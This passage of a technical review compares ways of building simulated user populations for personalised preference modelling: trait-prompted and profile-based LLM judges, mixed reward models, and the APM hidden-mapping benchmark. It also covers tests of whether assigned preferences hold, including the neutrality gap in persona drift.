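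Barreto and colleagues also tested a mismatch between training and held-out users by keeping p at 0.65 for the held-out users and varying it for the training users. The mismatch reduced the accuracy of both their personalised preference model and a non-personalised one, but it harmed the non-personalised model much more, especially as the training users approached an even split. This makes sense because opposite preferences cancel out when a model pools them. An evenly crossed population is therefore more suitable for training a model that can tell users apart than for training one that can't.

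The way researchers obtain their users also affects how much held-out users differ from training users. At the default setting of Barreto and colleagues, at most about 5% of held-out users would have exactly the same preferences as one of the 60 training users. In the 84-user population, no two users are the same. In APM with one active attribute, each test user shares a type with about 200 training users. A good result there shows that a method can recognise a familiar type from new prompts, but not that it can serve a new combination of preferences.

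Agarwal and colleagues score each of five personality traits on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. They draw each score from a normal distribution with a chosen mean and spread, then move any score outside the range to the nearest end. To test an agent on disagreeable customers, a team can set the mean for agreeableness to 0.2. This sampling can include moderate personalities as well as extreme ones.

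Moving out-of-range scores to the ends of the scale can create a cluster of extremely disagreeable customers that the designer may not have intended. With a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 16% of the draws would fall below zero and become exactly 0.

Random draws also create accidental correlations between traits. The correlation between two unrelated traits is typically around 0.11 in either direction among 84 sampled users, and around 0.33 among ten. In a crossed design it is exactly zero. Crossing is therefore the safer way to separate the effects of traits in a small population, but sampling becomes more attractive as the number of traits and users grows.

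A third approach starts from real people's profiles. Shenfeld and colleagues added their 50 synthetic judgments per prompt to PRISM by having GPT-4o play randomly chosen participants, based on each person's self-reported profile. A profile includes the person's values, age, education and religion, how much they care about qualities such as creativity and factuality, and the instructions they would give a chatbot. This produced about 110,000 judgments, covering about 3% of the possible combinations of profiles and response pairs.

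These profiles contain combinations that occur in real people, including ones a designer wouldn't think of. But they have the same problem as the ten analysts. One participant in her late teens or early twenties, with a university degree, asked for honest and concise feedback. If her simulated counterpart picks the shorter response, the reason could be her request, her age, her education or something else in the profile.

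A researcher could combine the approaches by making two copies of each real profile and changing only the requested length. Both copies would keep the profile's realistic background, and any consistent difference between them would be due to the length request.

### More users or more judgments

A researcher with a fixed budget can put many questions to a few users or a few questions to many. The bound that Barreto and colleagues derived helps with this choice. They state it in terms of a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts users' choices, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let L_S be the average loss on the judgments collected and L_D the expected loss on new judgments from the whole population. If m users make n judgments each, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

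$$|L_D - L_S| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

V_within measures how much the loss varies between judgments by the same user, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between users. The number of judgments per user, n, divides only V_within, so extra judgments from the same users help only up to a point.

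The 84 users with 100 judgments each provide 8,400 judgments. To work through the formula, set δ to 0.05, which makes g about 3.69, and suppose that the variance is 0.04 within users and 0.01 between them. These variances are only illustrative. The sum in the inner brackets is 0.0004 + 0.01 = 0.0104, and the bound is (3.69 + √(13.6 + 58.0)) / 252, or about 0.048. Other ways to spend the budget give these results:

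| Users | Judgments per user | Total judgments | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 10 | 840 | 0.0526 |
| 84 | 100 | 8,400 | 0.0482 |
| 84 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.0477 |
| 840 | 10 | 8,400 | 0.0126 |
| 8,400 | 1 | 8,400 | 0.0068 |

With 84 users, even an unlimited number of judgments barely lowers the bound. Spreading the same 8,400 judgments over 840 users cuts it by almost three-quarters, to about 0.013.

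The bound is lowest with one judgment per user, but that is rarely practical for personalisation. A model can't learn much about an individual from a single choice, and Barreto and colleagues usually gave their model 30 choices from each new user. Shenfeld and colleagues' method also needs several users to judge the same response pair. A moderate number of judgments from many users is a more useful target.

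The figures are better for comparing designs than for predicting errors, because they apply to a single model fixed in advance. For a model selected by training, Barreto and colleagues give a larger bound, which grows with the range of models training could have selected. The derivation also assumes fresh prompts for each user, whereas the 84 users all judged responses to the same 100 prompts. Sharing prompts makes disagreements between users easy to see but gives the model less evidence about how preferences carry over to other prompts.

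The experiments partly support adding users. Barreto and colleagues trained their personalised model, based on Gemma 1.1 2B, on between 20 and 100 simulated users, and its accuracy on held-out users improved as the number rose. However, they lengthened the training in proportion, to keep the number of judgments per user roughly constant. More users with more total judgments therefore helped, but the experiments did not test whether, for a fixed total number of judgments, it is better to have more users or more judgments from each.

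### Why copies don't count as new people

Making ten copies of each of the 84 simulated users is the easiest way to get 840, but it leaves m at 84, so the bound does not fall to 0.013. The formula requires m independent draws from the population of interest, and a copy has the same description as the original and therefore the same assigned preferences. If each of the ten copies makes 10 judgments, the researcher has in effect collected 100 judgments from one user.

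A researcher who only wants to know how a model performs on the 84 types doesn't need copies of them. The population already contains every type once, so it can't be an unusual sample of them. More judgments can still average out the judge model's inconsistency and cover more prompts.

Copies are useful when they add new evidence for recognising a type. Each copy in APM has different prompts, written in the style of the user's assigned attribute. Spohn and colleagues trained a classifier to infer a user's preferred response style from these prompts, then told Qwen-3.5-27B to write in that style. When they increased the number of training users from 500 to 4,000, or from about 25 to 200 per type, the ratio of wins to losses against the non-personalised baseline rose from 1.23 to 1.79. The number of types stayed at 20, but the classifier had more examples of each way of writing.

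The gap between simulated users and real people remains, and a researcher can add it to the bound. Let L_human be a model's expected loss on real people and L_sim its expected loss on the simulated population. Then

$$|L_{\text{human}} - L_S| \le |L_{\text{human}} - L_{\text{sim}}| + |L_{\text{sim}} - L_S|$$

Drawing more simulated users shrinks only the last term. Suppose the difference between people and simulated users, the first term on the right, is 0.10. Going from 84 to 840 independently drawn simulated users would lower the total from about 0.148 to 0.113, but no number of draws could guarantee a total below 0.10.

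Writing new user types is better than copying existing ones because new types can reveal failures on trait combinations missing from the first population. But they can't cover a preference that the trait list leaves out, such as a dislike of bulleted lists.

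## Giving each simulated user preferences

A combination of poles describes a user, but a researcher also needs a procedure that takes the user, a prompt and some responses, and returns a choice or a score. Researchers have done this by prompting a language model with the user's traits or a full personal profile, by mixing the scores of existing reward models, and by calculating preferences from a random table. Each procedure introduces its own artifacts into the data, and a preference model trained on the choices will learn those artifacts along with the preferences.

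### A judge told two traits

Shenfeld and colleagues simulated 84 users, using GPT-4o both to write the responses and to judge them. To create a contrasting pair, they used the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) to tell GPT-4o to write one response with two particular traits. They used different traits for the other response. GPT-4o then judged each pair once for every user. Each user's description was a single sentence, such as "You prefer concise and formal responses."

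The team took the question from AlpacaEval, a public test of how well models follow instructions. GPT-4o had to select the output that best matched the instruction and reply with only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". The wording allowed the preference to be subjective, but GPT-4o still had two criteria, the user's taste and how well each response answered the prompt. When these conflict, the user's description doesn't indicate how much quality that user would give up for style.

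The question also includes a worked example in which the correct choice is a textbook definition of an ophthalmologist rather than a description of a doctor who "pokes and prods at your eyes". Users who prefer humorous, informal replies get the same example, so each of their judgments follows a demonstration that goes against their taste. A researcher who reuses this prompt could drop the example or add a second one that favours the livelier answer.

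Language models often favour a response because of its position, which is why GPT-4o saw every pair in both orders. The team recorded 1 when it chose response A and 0 when it chose response B, then averaged the two records:

| Choice with A first | Choice with B first | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| A | B | 0.5 |
| B | A | 0.5 |
| B | B | 0 |

The averages form an 84 × 100 matrix of users and response pairs. A value of 0.5 means that GPT-4o chose a different response when the two responses swapped places. In both middle rows, it chose the same position twice.

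A value of 0.5 can come from a user who likes the two responses equally or from one with a clear preference. Suppose a user's score for A exceeds the score for B by g, and whichever response comes first gets a bonus of b. The probability of choosing A is then σ(g + b) when A comes first and σ(g − b) when it comes second. The concise, formal user in the bread example had a gap of 1.5, so with a bonus of 1, the probability of choosing A is 0.92 when A comes first and 0.62 when it comes second.

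The average over the two orders is 0.77, compared with 0.82 if position had no effect, so averaging preserves the direction of this preference but understates its strength. If the two answers are sampled independently, they will contradict each other about 40% of the time, and the matrix will then contain 0.5 even though the user has a definite favourite. If GPT-4o instead always gives its more probable answer, a 0.5 appears only when the position bonus is larger than the score gap.

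This matters in training because a preference model fitted to the averages treats 0.5 as an even chance, and may learn indifference where there was only a position effect. Repeated answers can distinguish the two, which two answers per pair can't. Over ten repetitions in each order, an indifferent user should choose A about five times in both, whereas a judge driven by position might choose A ten times in one order and never in the other.

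The advantage of this procedure is that two users' prompts differ only in the names of their traits. If the concise, formal user and the verbose, formal user choose differently on many pairs, the word "concise" or "verbose" is almost certainly the reason. The disadvantage is that GPT-4o determines everything else, including what each word means and how much weight each trait gets. Because GPT-4o also wrote the responses, it applies the same idea of "engaging" when writing them and when choosing between them, which makes the choices more consistent than those of people who each understand the word differently.

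### A judge given a whole profile

Some researchers give the judge a much longer description and let it work out what such a person would like. *PERSONA* (July 2024) has 1,586 personas, which draw on a list of 33 attributes. GPT-4 rejected census-based profiles that contradicted themselves, about 8.5% of the total. The team added scores for five personality traits, then had GPT-4 write open-ended details such as lifestyle. One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who is extremely extraverted, supports the Democrats and enjoys gardening.

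The prompts are 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 classed as controversial. GPT-4 first answered each question without seeing a profile. Then it read a persona's profile, criticised the answer from that persona's point of view and rewrote it. The team recorded the persona as preferring the rewrite. This produced 317,200 preference pairs, 200 for each persona.

The team assumed that every persona would prefer the answer rewritten for it, rather than having a judge choose. When they asked GPT-4 to play the personas and choose, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. This is weaker support for the assumption than it looks, because GPT-4 had written both answers and would also have picked the rewrites if they were better answers for anybody.

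The rewriting instructions cause a more serious problem for research on style. For every persona, they stated that the persona preferred short answers and would hate a long one, and they required the rewrite to use fewer tokens than the original. Wherever GPT-4 complied, the preferred answer is the shorter one, so a preference model could predict the label by comparing lengths and ignoring the user. The population therefore can't be used to test whether a method distinguishes people who want concise answers from people who want verbose ones.

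Pairing two rewrites, each written for a different persona, would prevent a model from scoring well just by learning a shared taste for short or well-written answers. If one answer was rewritten for a retired manager and the other for a ten-year-old who likes drawing, the researcher can record each persona as preferring its own. Every pair then appears twice with opposite labels, so a model that ignores the user gets exactly half of the labels right. The researcher would still be assuming that each persona prefers the answer written for it.

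In 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues added synthetic judgments to PRISM. They kept 2,262 controversial prompts and took one existing response to each. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, rewrote the response for one randomly chosen participant, using instructions adapted from *PERSONA* but without the demand for brevity. GPT-4o then played each of 50 randomly chosen participants and compared the original with the rewrite, in both orders. They told it to choose the response that suited that user and to ignore which was better in general.

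Hardly any of the 50 participants were the person the rewrite was meant for, so they could reasonably choose either response. The data therefore contains real disagreement, which the assumed labels lack. The judgments cover only about 3% of the full matrix of participants and pairs. Each participant judges 75 pairs on average, but any two participants share only two or three. That is too few to learn much from comparing them directly, so a preference model has to connect them through the many others who judged the same pairs.

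However the researcher obtains the labels, a profile is an indirect guide to style. Knowing that someone loves gardening doesn't help predict whether they like bulleted lists, and a judge asked to choose on the retired manager's behalf may fall back on a stereotype about older people. *PERSONA* tested for this by adding single attributes to short personas and measuring how much the simulated choices changed. No single attribute dominated, which is evidence against the crudest stereotyping.

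The controversial prompts add to the difficulty, because two simulated participants who disagree about an answer on immigration may be reacting to its politics rather than its style. Profiles are better suited to studying opinions, or topics where a person's background plausibly matters. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), for instance, describes language models that receive readers' profiles and choose between explanations of the same fact-check. Their choices are used to train a system that rewrites explanations for each reader. The checklist in *Whose Personae?* sets out what such studies should report, including the source of the profiles, the population they represent and the intended application.

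### Reward models mixed into users

In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) built simulated users from ten publicly available, non-personalised reward models instead of written descriptions. Such models tend to agree when one response is clearly bad, but the team expected them to differ when every response was good. They therefore collected eight responses from leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts, and scored every response with all ten reward models.

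A simulated user is a set of ten weights. User i's score for response y to prompt x is the weighted sum of the reward models' scores:

$$R^i(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \, \mathrm{RM}_b(x, y)$$

Here $\mathrm{RM}_b$ is the score from reward model b, and $w_b^i$ is the weight user i gives to it. Users with different weights can prefer different answers. For example, suppose one reward model scores a short answer 3 and a long one 1, while a second scores the short answer 1 and the long one 2. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores the short answer 2.6 and the long one 1.2. A user with the weights reversed scores them 1.4 and 1.8, and so prefers the long answer.

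Zollo and colleagues draw each user's weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. A single setting, α, controls how evenly a typical user spreads the weight. The sum of a user's squared weights measures how concentrated the weights are. It is 1 for a user who relies on a single model and 0.1 for one who weights all ten equally, and its average across users is (1 + α)/(1 + 10α).

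| α | Average sum of squared weights | Two-model user with the same concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 96% and 4% |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 82% and 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 66% and 34% |

The team tested these three values of α with 1,000 users each. At 0.01, the users cluster around the ten reward models, so the population is close to ten distinct users, each repeated about a hundred times. At large values of α, all users approach equal weights and therefore the same preferences. The team used 0.05 for most of their work.

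The whole collection needs 832,160 reward-model scores. After that, simulating even a million users takes only arithmetic, whereas each extra user in the two-trait population needs another 200 calls to GPT-4o. The scores also stay fixed if a company changes or withdraws its model. However, the team had to score responses one at a time because some reward models give different results when they process several together.

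Reward models may use different scales, which can distort a mix of their raw scores. If the second model in the example above had scored the answers 10 and 20 instead of 1 and 2, the user who gives it only 20% of the weight would score the short answer 4.4 and the long one 4.8. The user's choice would flip even though neither model had changed its ranking. The formula doesn't correct for this, so a researcher should first rescale each model's scores to a comparable spread. Judging by its name, one of the ten models probably outputs a cost, in which case the sign of its scores must also be reversed.

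The positive weights also limit what users can want. If all ten reward models score A above B, every possible user prefers A, because every term in the weighted sum is higher for A. So no simulated user can prefer a rude reply to a polite one unless at least one reward model scores the rude one higher. This rules out some implausible users, but may also exclude real minorities whose tastes were outweighed in the reward models' training data.

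For stylistic research, the main drawback is that the weights don't correspond to named stylistic traits, so a researcher can't set a user to "concise and formal" in advance. Zollo and colleagues instead fitted a separate regression to each user's most and least preferred responses. The users tended to favour educational value and dislike high formality, to different degrees, but had no uniform preference about length or lists. A researcher could use such regressions to find users who appear to like concise, formal replies. But those users might share other tastes too, so comparing them with other users would not isolate these two preferences as cleanly as a factorial design would.

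### The case against persona prompts

Zollo and colleagues chose this procedure partly because they found the preferences produced by persona prompts too uniform. For comparison, they had one of their reward models score the eight responses to each prompt on behalf of 500 personas from PersonaHub, a public collection. Most personas preferred the same response on nearly 90% of prompts, whereas most users simulated with the mixed reward models did so on only about half. With the mixed reward models, at least five of the eight responses were somebody's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts, compared with 30% for the personas.

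The result is a good reason to distrust that combination of model and personas, but it doesn't carry over easily to a judge like GPT-4o that has explicit stylistic instructions. The experiment tested a single reward model, and training a model to score answers doesn't prepare it to play a character. The personas described people, which gave the model little basis for judging style differently. Descriptions that name opposite styles, such as verbose and concise, should divide users much more sharply. The comparison also gave the mixed population twice as many users, which made it more likely that at least one would prefer an unpopular response.

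More disagreement is not always better. Users who chose among the eight responses at random would be more diverse than either population, but no system could learn anything about them. Zollo and colleagues say they don't intend their users to be faithful copies of people. They compare them to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that led to useful methods even though its task of telling apart 120 breeds of dog was artificial.

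### Preferences computed from a hidden mapping

In the APM benchmark, Spohn and colleagues give the language model judge an even smaller role. A formula determines what each user wants, and the judge only measures how strongly a response shows each stylistic property. Each user also has a writing style, and a tested system must learn to predict the user's preferences from it.

Each user u has a list of numbers $a_u$, with one entry per attribute. An entry of +1 means that the user writes in that way, −1 means that the user writes in the opposite way, and 0 means that the attribute is inactive. A table C, the hidden mapping, turns this list into preferences about responses:

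$$p_u = C\,a_u$$

Each row of C corresponds to a response principle and each column to a user attribute. A positive entry for "persuasive" in $p_u$ means the user likes persuasive replies, a negative one means the user wants replies that avoid persuasion, and the size of the entry is the strength of the preference. By default, each row and column of C has a single non-zero entry, randomly set to +1 or −1, so each attribute controls one principle. With ten principles and ten attributes, there are about 3.7 billion such tables, and the team averaged their results over ten of them.

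gpt-oss-120b rewrote ordinary UltraChat prompts to reflect each user's attributes, giving users a recognisable way of writing. Enthusiastic users open with phrases such as "hey there" and "thrilled to". The rewriting is sometimes heavy-handed. "Nervous about" appears over 6,000 times as often in the anxious users' prompts as in the comparison prompts. "Tech savvy" is about 190 times as common among the tech-savvy users, though few real tech-savvy people would describe themselves that way in a question. The opposite traits can be much less noticeable. For example, users who are the opposite of anxious have no phrase nearly as distinctive.

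The tested system receives two rewritten prompts per user by default. It doesn't see $a_u$ or C, or even the list of attributes, but it does know the response principles. During training it can also submit responses to the training users and get back their scores. To calculate a score, the judge rates the response from 1 to 10 on each principle separately, and the formula weights the ratings by the user's preferences:

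$$r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\, J_j(y)$$

Here $J_j(y)$ is the judge's rating of response $y$ on principle $j$, and $r$ is the reward. The judge never assesses whether a response suits a particular user, a task where it could confuse general quality with personalisation.

Here is a small example with two attributes, verbose and enthusiastic, and two principles, elaborate and casual. A user who writes verbose but dry prompts has $a_u$ = (1, −1). Suppose the random draw makes enthusiastic writers dislike elaborate replies and verbose writers dislike casual ones:

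$$p_u = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This user is the opposite of enthusiastic, so the minus signs cancel and the user likes elaborate replies but dislikes casual ones. An ordinary reply rated 6 for elaborate and 4 for casual scores 6 − 4 = 2. A reply adapted to the user, rated 9 for elaborate and 1 for casual, scores 9 − 1 = 8.

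### Why ignoring the user earns nothing

The random table gives the benchmark a fixed zero point. Theorem 1 of Spohn and colleagues concerns a system that doesn't use the user's history, and calls its response $y_0$. It makes two assumptions:

- Every entry of C has an average of zero over the random draws.
- C is independent of the user's attributes, the prompt and the response $y_0$.

The expected reward is then exactly zero, whatever the judge's biases. To prove it, write out the reward in full and take the average of each term:

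$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{j,i} \mathbb{E}\big[C_{ji}\, a_{u,i}\, J_j(y_0)\big] = \sum_{j,i} \mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_{u,i}\, J_j(y_0)\big] = 0$$

The first step holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The second uses independence, which makes the average of a product equal the product of the averages. The first factor of every term is zero by assumption, so the second factor, which contains all the judge's biases, has no effect.

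In the two-trait example there are eight possible tables, and they give the verbose, dry user each of the four combinations of preferences twice. The ordinary reply earns the following rewards, first with the ratings above and then with a biased judge that adds 3 points to every rating for "elaborate":

| User's preferences | Ratings of 6 and 4 | Ratings of 9 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Likes elaborate, likes casual | 10 | 13 |
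| Likes elaborate, dislikes casual | 2 | 5 |
| Dislikes elaborate, likes casual | −2 | −5 |
| Dislikes both | −10 | −13 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

The random table is needed even when equal numbers of users are at each pole, because the way people write affects the replies they get. Suppose an ordinary chatbot answers verbose prompts with replies rated 8 for "elaborate" and terse prompts with replies rated 4. If verbose writers always liked elaborate replies and terse writers always disliked them, the rewards would be 8 and −4, and the chatbot would average 2 just by matching its users' style. When the table reverses the preferences, the same replies earn −8 and 4, an average of −2, so the two cases cancel.

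The proof holds for any response that is independent of C, even if the system reads the history and applies a stereotype, such as reassuring everyone who sounds anxious. Such a system also has an expected reward of zero. To do better, a system needs information about the table, which it can only get from the training users' scores.

An unpersonalised system scores zero only on average over many tables, so it can score above or below zero on any one of them. In the echo example, the average over ten independent tables would typically differ from zero by about 0.6. Spohn and colleagues also compare the personalised response with a non-personalised one for the same user, which removes some of this noise.

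Win rates need a slightly stronger assumption than rewards. If an entry of C is +1 two-thirds of the time and −2 one-third of the time, its average is zero, but a response that always has more of the corresponding principle would win two out of three comparisons for a user with that attribute. Spohn and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which assumes that $C a_u$ and its negative are equally likely for any given user. Random signs guarantee this. Wins and losses are then equally likely between two systems that both ignore the user, so the win rate is exactly 50% if ties count as half a win.

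### What the random mapping removes

The drawback of this neutrality is that APM deliberately removes any real link between how people write and what they like. Anxious writers may well want gentle replies more often than other people do, and people who write at length may be more willing to read long replies. A company that had learned such tendencies from its customers would be right to use them to guess what a new customer likes. That knowledge doesn't help in APM, where anxious writers are as likely to dislike gentle replies as to like them.

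A poor result in APM therefore doesn't mean that a system would serve real people badly, because the system may rely on tendencies that hold in practice. A good result shows that the system can learn an arbitrary rule from the scores of up to 4,000 training users and apply it to new users, but not that people's prompts reveal their tastes.

In another respect, APM ties preferences too closely to attributes. All users with the same attributes have exactly the same preferences, so a system that identifies a user's attributes and learns the table has complete information about that user's preferences. Two real people who both write tersely may want opposite things. Test users also provide only their prompts, whereas a real person might complain that the first answer was too long.

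A researcher could put some realism back by estimating average links from human data and adding random variation around them. The proof shows what would happen to the zero point. If the average table is $\bar{C}$ instead of zero, a system that ignores the user has an expected reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{j,i} \bar{C}_{ji}\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_{u,i}\, J_j(y_0)\big]$$

This baseline is generally not zero, and it again depends on the judge's biases. The researcher could still measure it by running an unpersonalised system and comparing every other system with it. But the researcher could no longer tell whether a gain over the baseline came from inferring individuals' preferences or from applying a good stereotype. This may not matter for a product, since users benefit either way, but it matters a great deal for a study of whether models can infer preferences.

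The best procedure depends on the claim a researcher wants to make:

| Procedure | Example | Fits when | Does not fit when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge told a few traits | The 84 users of Shenfeld and colleagues | The researcher wants to trace choices to named traits, or check that a method can recover them | The strength of each preference must be known, or each user has many preferences |
| Judge given a full profile | *PERSONA* and the PRISM-based set of Shenfeld and colleagues | The study concerns opinions, or needs the mixed backgrounds of real people | The researcher needs to know which attribute caused a choice, or wants to isolate style |
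| Mixed reward models | Zollo and colleagues | A method needs thousands of users with preferences of varying strength at low cost | The design requires named poles, or tastes that no available reward model has |
| Hidden mapping | Spohn and colleagues | The question is whether a system can learn to infer preferences from writing without relying on stereotypes | The question is how well a system would use the links that exist among real people |

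## Checking that each user has the intended preferences

A description such as "prefers concise and formal responses" states the preferences the researcher intended. The judge model may still choose by position or general quality, or give the user preferences that nobody assigned. A few small tests can reveal this before the researcher trains anything on the choices. The first should check the assigned trait, because a judge that ignores the description will look stable in every test for unwanted side effects of the description.

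### Does the assigned trait change the choice?

This test needs pairs of responses with the same content that differ in one trait. To check length, a researcher writes a concise and a verbose version of each answer and shows both to two users who differ only in that trait, such as "concise and formal" and "verbose and formal". If the first user picks the concise version 90% of the time and the second picks it 15% of the time, the trait has an effect of 75 percentage points. An effect near zero means the judge did not use the trait word or the two versions were too alike.

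Comparing two opposite poles is safer than comparing one pole with a default user. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, described a cautious user to eight models, including GPT-5.5, and found almost no difference from a baseline user. But the baseline description already mentioned a preference for "low-risk, safe options", and every model had picked the safe option on all 30 risk questions, so the cautious description could not make their choices any safer. When the team deleted the baseline's statements about risk, the same cautious description changed choices in all six open-weight models they tested. Politeness could cause the same problem in a stylistic population. If a judge picks the polite reply by default, "polite" will seem to have no effect until the researcher compares it with "rude".

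The same judgments can show whether a judge picks the same response in both presentation orders. A consistent judge always does, a judge that chooses at random does about half the time, and one that always picks the first response never does. Shenfeld and colleagues did not report how often the two orders agreed, but anyone with their matrix could work this out by counting the values of 0.5.

A single agreement rate for the whole population would be hard to interpret, though, because some response pairs don't differ on either of a user's active traits. For those pairs, it isn't a fault if the judge's choice changes when the order of the responses is swapped, whereas a user who prefers concise replies should choose a 40-word answer over a 400-word one in either order. Researchers should therefore calculate agreement separately for the pairs that differ on a user's active traits.

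In populations with a hidden mapping, a formula sets the preferences, so they can't depart from the assignment. The users' writing can, however. Spohn and colleagues checked it by looking for two-word phrases that were common in one type of user's prompts and rare elsewhere. They scored each phrase $g$ by its contribution to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

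$$P(g \mid \text{type}) \, \log \frac{P(g \mid \text{type})}{P(g \mid \text{others})}$$

"Highly constrained" users were hard to recognise by this measure. Their top phrase scored 0.10, compared with 2.40 for anxious users. A low score doesn't prove that a type is unrecognisable, because a classifier can combine many weak clues. But if a personalised system fails on such users, the researcher should first check whether their prompts contained enough evidence to recognise them.

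### Do the other traits stay still?

Changing one of a simulated user's preferences should not affect unrelated ones. Ren and colleagues tested this by switching the user's description from liking variable outcomes to liking stable ones. For example, this should change the user's choice between two sales regions with the same expected volume, one variable and one stable. It should not change their choice between two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter.

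They ran the phone-case test under three conditions:

- **Unstated:** the description covers only the attitude to risk.
- **Directional:** the description adds a colour preference, such as a strong preference for muted finishes.
- **Neutral:** the description adds that the user has "no consistent leaning" in colour saturation.

A judge can pass the directional test by picking whichever colour the description names. The neutral test is harder because the judge must keep attitude to risk from affecting the colour choice without being told which colour to choose. A user passes the neutral test if they pick pewter equally often under both attitudes to risk, even if that is 70% of the time.

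To measure the shift, the team used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. With only two options it reduces to

$$S = \big|P(\text{pewter} \mid \text{likes risk}) - P(\text{pewter} \mid \text{avoids risk})\big|$$

They counted a choice as shifting if $S$ exceeded 0.15, or 15 percentage points. They calculated $S$ separately for each option order and set of answer labels, then averaged the results, so that a shift of +20 points in one order and −20 in the other would not cancel out.

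Ren and colleagues first ran the test on 477 "worlds", synthetic decisions whose rules made the switched preference irrelevant to the other choice. The worlds paired risk with colour, and patience (whether to take a larger reward later or a smaller one now) with sound. They came from only 40 question texts with different settings, and the team had also used nearly all of those texts when choosing their prompts. The second test therefore used 200 new questions, 160 to detect unwanted shifts and 40 to check that the intended effect survived. These also paired risk with hue and patience with layout.

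With nothing stated about the other preference, the average distance in a separate validation set ranged from 0.60 to 0.78 across five open-weight models. Stating a direction removed nearly all of the drift, but stating neutrality did not:

| Statement about the other preference | Share of 477 worlds that shifted | Shifts in the 160 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Directional | 0–3.6% | At most 1 in 320 comparisons per model |
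| Neutral | 37.7–76.3% | 51–81% of questions |

The ranges cover the five models in each test. The team had set a limit of 5% of worlds. All five models met it with a stated direction, but none did with stated neutrality. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap.

The shifts under neutrality were systematic. Choices that shifted in both the unstated and the neutral condition shifted in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases in the worlds and 419 of 447 in the new questions. The neutral statement did not remove the models' association between risk-taking and vivid colours.

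Asking a model whether it has understood the user doesn't reveal the problem. In 515 of 800 tests on the new questions, the models reported the neutral preference with at least 90% accuracy, but their choices still shifted by more than 15 points.

The team traced most of the drift to the moment when a model compares the options. They blocked attention, the mechanism through which earlier words influence later ones, between the options and the description of risk. This cut the drift by 72–88%, but it also removed almost all of the intended effect on risk choices. With a stated colour preference, by contrast, the model still uses the risk description, but the colour preference outweighs it. A neutral statement contains no preference that could outweigh the risk description.

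### Why inactive traits are vulnerable

In the 84-user population, each prompt names two traits and leaves five unstated, as in the unstated condition. If a judge associates formality with seriousness, a user described as formal and concise will tend to reject jokes, even though humour is inactive for that user. Part of the difference between the 12 formal users and the 12 informal ones will then come from humour.

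The factorial design can't remove this error, because it balances the traits that researchers assign and the judge adds the association afterwards. Based on the neutral condition, adding "this user has no preference about humour" may not help much either. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test whether the unstated traits stayed constant.

Whether such drift matters depends on how the simulated population is used. People who like formal replies may well like fewer jokes, and a population meant to resemble real people could include that link if human data supports it. But a researcher who wants to attribute an effect to formality alone needs to know whether the judge has added the link.

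A hidden mapping avoids this problem, because the judge never sees a description of the user.

The evidence for stylistic populations is indirect because the three-condition tests covered risk and time preferences and their effects on choices of colour, sound and layout, not the style of a chatbot's response. Ren and colleagues tested only open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in GPT-4o or a current frontier model is unknown. The gap also varied between models. When the colours were red and blue at equal saturation, OLMo-2-32B and Qwen3-32B hardly shifted, while Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-2-27B shifted on more than four-fifths of the questions.

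Still, the study gives good reason to run the same test on style. A researcher can write 20 response pairs for each of the seven traits, with the two responses in a pair differing only in that trait. One round, in which 14 single-trait users judge all 140 pairs in both orders, takes 3,920 judgments. The results fill a seven-by-seven table. The diagonal shows how strongly each trait preference affects choices between responses that differ in that trait, and the other 42 cells show the spillover into choices about other traits.

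If the judge returns only its choice, one round is not enough to apply the 15-point threshold to individual pairs. Even with ten repetitions per user, two users who both choose at random would differ by more than 15 points about half the time, compared with about 3% of the time with 100 repetitions. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem in their three-condition tests by reading the exact probability of each answer, which is available from open-weight models.

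Small leanings matter more as the population grows. Suppose spillover makes each of 84 users choose the formal response 65% of the time when they should be indifferent. A standard significance test at the 5% level would then show a population-wide preference for formal responses roughly 80% of the time. According to a formula derived by Ren and colleagues, the leaning can be no more than about 1.6 points if this risk is to stay at 5% with 100 independent users, and the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of users. The 15-point threshold is therefore useful for finding serious faults but far too loose to certify a large population.

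### Repairing the drift

The most reliable fix is to give every trait a direction. Ren and colleagues also tried a version of this on eight larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6. A description that mentioned only risk shifted 88–100% of choices about everyday style. Adding a preference for plain, understated designs reduced this to 0–3%, although each figure is based on only 32 responses. The 64-user and 128-user designs already give every trait a direction, which should protect them from the neutrality gap but makes their descriptions long.

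Adding a stated preference can also weaken the trait under study. When Ren and colleagues added a preference for muted colours or quiet sounds, Qwen3-32B kept only 82% of the intended effect of risk or patience. A user described as both humorous and formal may also be less humorous than one described only as humorous, so the researcher should measure the assigned trait again after any repair.

Other instructions worked less well. The team tried rewording the neutral statement, limiting the scope of the risk preference, forbidding the model to draw inferences from it, and adding a detailed life story. None consistently removed the drift, and with the life stories, 40.5–71.1% of worlds still shifted.

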